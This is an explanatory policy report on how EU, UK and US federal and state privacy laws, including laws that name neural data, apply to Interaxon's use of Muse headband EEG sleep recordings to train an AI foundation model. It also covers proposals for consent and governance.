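In *Governing neuro-AI*, a statement to the European Commission on 8 September 2026, the EU's Ethics Advice Mechanism says governments should consider "neuro-AI infrastructures" as well as individual recordings. These include the device, the data pipeline, the model, the cloud service and the company's business practices. The advisers argue that such systems can infer mental states and influence people through continuous feedback, and that rules on the data alone do not fully address this.

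Muse is a modest example of such a system, since it plays sounds meant to change the sleep it measures. A customer could properly consent to every recording and still know little about how the sounds affect them. The Ethics Advice Mechanism also acknowledges that many of the abilities it discusses are unevenly developed, and it asks for proportionate rules. The statement is advice and gives users no new rights.

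### US federal law

The US health privacy law HIPAA applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and the businesses that handle data for them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains that it does not cover a company selling a device directly to consumers if no such organisation is involved. HIPAA could therefore protect a person's overnight EEG if a hospital recorded it with a Muse headband, but not if the person recorded it at home with Muse's app.

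Calling the headband a wellness product does not restrict what others do with the results, either. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that a disclaimer that a device gives no medical diagnosis would not stop an employer or insurer from asking for its output, or a court from demanding it in a custody dispute.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but the FTC Act does not require a company to have a privacy policy or give customers access to their data. Antonopoulos adds in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC has to apply its tests for unfairness and deception case by case. It would have to decide, for example, whether Interaxon's silence about AI training misled customers about something important to them.

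However, the FTC can obtain an order that most customers cannot, requiring a company to delete models developed from their data. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete the models it had developed from users' photographs because the company had allegedly misled users about facial recognition. A similar order over brain recordings would cover the models trained on them as well as the recordings themselves. The FTC also warned AI companies in 2024 that quietly changing their terms to cover data they had already collected could be unfair or deceptive.

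Two narrower laws might help some users. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers apps that track sleep, but it deals with unauthorised access and disclosure, and a company may train its own model without disclosing any data. Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers consumer health data and lets individuals sue, which is rare among American privacy laws.

Three Democratic senators, Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, wrote to the FTC in April 2025 about companies that collect brain data. ZME Science reports that they asked it to investigate possible violations, make companies report how they use and share the data, apply children's privacy rules and write clear standards for consent and storage. They also wanted limits on secondary uses, naming AI training as an example. They sent the letter a month after Muse introduced the FBM and well before *Science* reported on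 Interaxon.

The same senators later introduced the MIND Act, which would give the FTC $10 million and a year to study whether existing law is adequate, according to Mathews (2025) in *Neurotech Laws and Legislation Update*. The study would cover other signals that can reveal a mental state, such as heart rate variability and sleep patterns. The bill would not itself restrict AI training. Davis Wright Tremaine reported in 2026 that the bill had not advanced and was unlikely to in an election year.

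### State laws that name neural data

At least six states have passed privacy laws that expressly cover neural data, and four of those laws are in force. Most of the laws distinguish the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) from the peripheral nervous system, which connects it to the rest of the body.

| State | In force | What counts | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Central and peripheral activity, if the company uses or intends to use it for identification | Opt-in |
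| California | January 2025 | Central and peripheral activity, excluding inferences from non-neural data | Opt-out of some uses, if the company infers characteristics |
| Montana | October 2025 | Central and peripheral activity, excluding effects such as movement and breathing rate | Opt-in, with separate consent beyond the primary purpose |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Central activity only | Opt-in, and the use must be reasonably necessary |
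| Delaware | January 2027 | Neural data, plus inferences that reveal other sensitive information | Opt-in, and the use must be reasonably necessary and proportionate |
| Vermont | January 2028 | Central activity only | Opt-in, and the use must be reasonably necessary |

EEG measures brain activity directly, so it fits all these descriptions except for Colorado's condition about identification. In Connecticut and Vermont, the pulse and movement readings from the same headband would not be neural data. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, criticises definitions limited to the central nervous system and argues that even broader ones are not enough, because companies can learn a lot about a person's mental life from other data.

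Colorado's condition about identifying people leaves a bigger gap. In *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, Victory (2025) doubts that the law covers many consumer devices, because companies do not currently use neural data to identify people.

Montana's law requires a customer's consent before a company can transfer neural data out of the United States, which would matter to Interaxon because it is in Toronto. But the law's definition of a regulated "entity" comes from a genetic privacy law and mentions only organisations that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data. Mathews writes that the legislative history suggests a broader intention. Unless a court agrees, Interaxon may not have to follow the law.

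Connecticut requires companies to state whether they use personal data to train large language models. This is the only requirement in the table's laws aimed at telling customers about AI training, but it probably wouldn't cover the FBM, which is trained on EEG, not text.

Vermont's law comes closest to addressing this issue. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) explains that accepting broad terms of use does not count as consent, and that even proper consent covers only uses reasonably necessary for the purpose the data was collected for. Cooley sees a credible argument that a company can train its own AI on the data to improve the product the customer signed up for. Training models for third parties or licensing data to drug researchers would be much harder to justify. The attorney general and the courts will have to decide which uses count as reasonably necessary.

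The two newest laws may not apply to Interaxon. Vermont's covers companies that handle the sensitive data of at least 3,000 residents, while Delaware's generally starts at 10,000 residents but counts any kind of personal data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*. When the governor signed Delaware's law, Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026) described its threshold as the lowest in the nation. Even so, if all 500,000 Muse members lived in the United States and were spread evenly by population, only about 950 would be in Vermont and 1,500 in Delaware. Visitors to Muse's website might bring the Delaware total above the threshold.

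All these general privacy laws exempt de-identified data on similar terms, and Montana's genetic privacy law has a comparable test. The data must not be reasonably linkable to a person, and the company must take measures to keep it that way, promise publicly not to re-identify anyone and hold recipients to the same promise. Deleting names and email addresses is not enough by itself. Colorado and California also require that nobody can reasonably use the data to infer information about an individual, which is a demanding standard for a night of EEG.

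California considered a simpler rule, SB 44. According to CalMatters, the bill would have let companies use neural data from brain-computer interfaces only for the purpose for which they collected it, and would have required them to delete it afterward. The bill failed in February 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB44*.

### One recording under three laws

Suppose a customer recorded a night of sleep in 2022, and Interaxon removed their name and used the recording to train the FBM in late 2024 without telling them.

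If the customer lived in Leicester, the main issue would be whether Interaxon could still link the recording to them. If it could, UK law required the company to tell the customer about a new purpose before using the recording for it, so a press release in March 2025 would have come too late. Interaxon would also have needed a legal basis for the training and, if the recording counted as health data, an extra condition such as explicit consent. Its best defence would be that the recording was already anonymous. Even then, removing the name was a use of personal data, and the company would have to justify doing that without telling the customer.

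In Colorado, the rules on neural data had been in force for a few months. They would require opt-in consent only if Interaxon used the recording for identification. The company would say it was training a sleep and meditation model. However, its researchers have described a training method that teaches a model which recordings come from the same person. If Interaxon used this method for the FBM, a regulator could argue that recognising people was part of the training. The argument is plausible but stretches the ordinary meaning of identification, since the model never has to link a recording to a name. If the argument failed, Colorado's general privacy law would still restrict uses incompatible with the original purpose, if Interaxon handled enough residents' data for that law to apply.

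California added neural data to its privacy law on 1 January 2025, so the new category would not cover training completed in 2024. The state's ordinary privacy rules could still require a company to disclose how it uses personal information, but they apply only to larger businesses, such as those with annual revenue above about $26.6 million. Interaxon's revenue is not public.

If the training had happened in February 2025, the EEG could have counted as sensitive information, because Interaxon collects it to infer things about the sleeper. Customers would have had the right to limit its use, but training could have started without their agreement. California's regulations also let companies use sensitive information to improve their own products. This permission could cover an FBM that improves the sleep report, but it would be a much weaker justification for a model offered to drug companies.

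The customer in Leicester therefore has the strongest case, especially as they could bring it themselves. In Colorado, the attorney general and district attorneys enforce the privacy law. California lets individuals sue under its privacy law only over certain data breaches, so a customer there with a complaint about AI training would depend on the state to act.

### The Duke proposal and the cost to research

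Hanley and colleagues at Duke University think brain models need rules specifically for their training data. They divide the problem into privacy, consent, bias, benefit sharing and governance. For each area, they propose baseline safeguards and questions for future work. They intend the safeguards as interim measures while the field develops. They name Muse as one of the companies putting such models into headbands.

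They depart from the usual debate about AI mainly by shifting the focus from ownership and copyright, which dominate arguments about text and images, to stewardship, dignity and collective governance. This makes sense for EEG because even if customers owned their recordings, a company could ask them to sign the rights away in the same policy that few people read. A steward would still have duties after the customer agreed. Davis Wright Tremaine describes a related legal idea, that companies holding such data should owe their users a duty of loyalty regardless of the terms of service. Critics reply that this would conflict with companies' duties to their shareholders.

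Another strength of the Duke approach is that it covers benefit sharing as well as consent. A privacy law could require customers' consent to the training without giving them any share in the result.

The usual objection to strict rules is that they would slow medical research. Hanley and colleagues offer a good example in Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a brain disorder that affects about one person in a million a year. Practitioners might need ten years to collect around 100 cases for a detector built in the traditional way, while a foundation model trained first on other people's recordings could need far fewer. Researchers also reuse old hospital recordings, and finding thousands of former patients to ask for new consent could be impossible.

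The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) proposes a compromise, arguing that laws based on use can protect basic researchers "without freezing science". Under such laws, a hospital studying seizures and a company targeting advertisements would face different rules, even if both used EEG. MLex's *Don't ban neurotech, ensure strong regulation of brain data, watchdog report says* (2026) reports a similar position from the ICO's jury, which rejected an outright ban because it could hinder medical advances, but wanted robust regulation.

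A rule based on use is harder to apply to a foundation model, because a developer trains it before choosing all its uses. Regulators could require consent for the training and then separate approval for sensitive applications, which would make more work for developers.

The objection to asking permission is much weaker for Muse users, because Interaxon can reach its customers through an app and does not have to trace hospital patients from twenty years ago. Even if only a very small share of customers had agreed, their recordings could have supplied the 50,000 hours the company acknowledges using, so an opt-in question would hardly have prevented the research.
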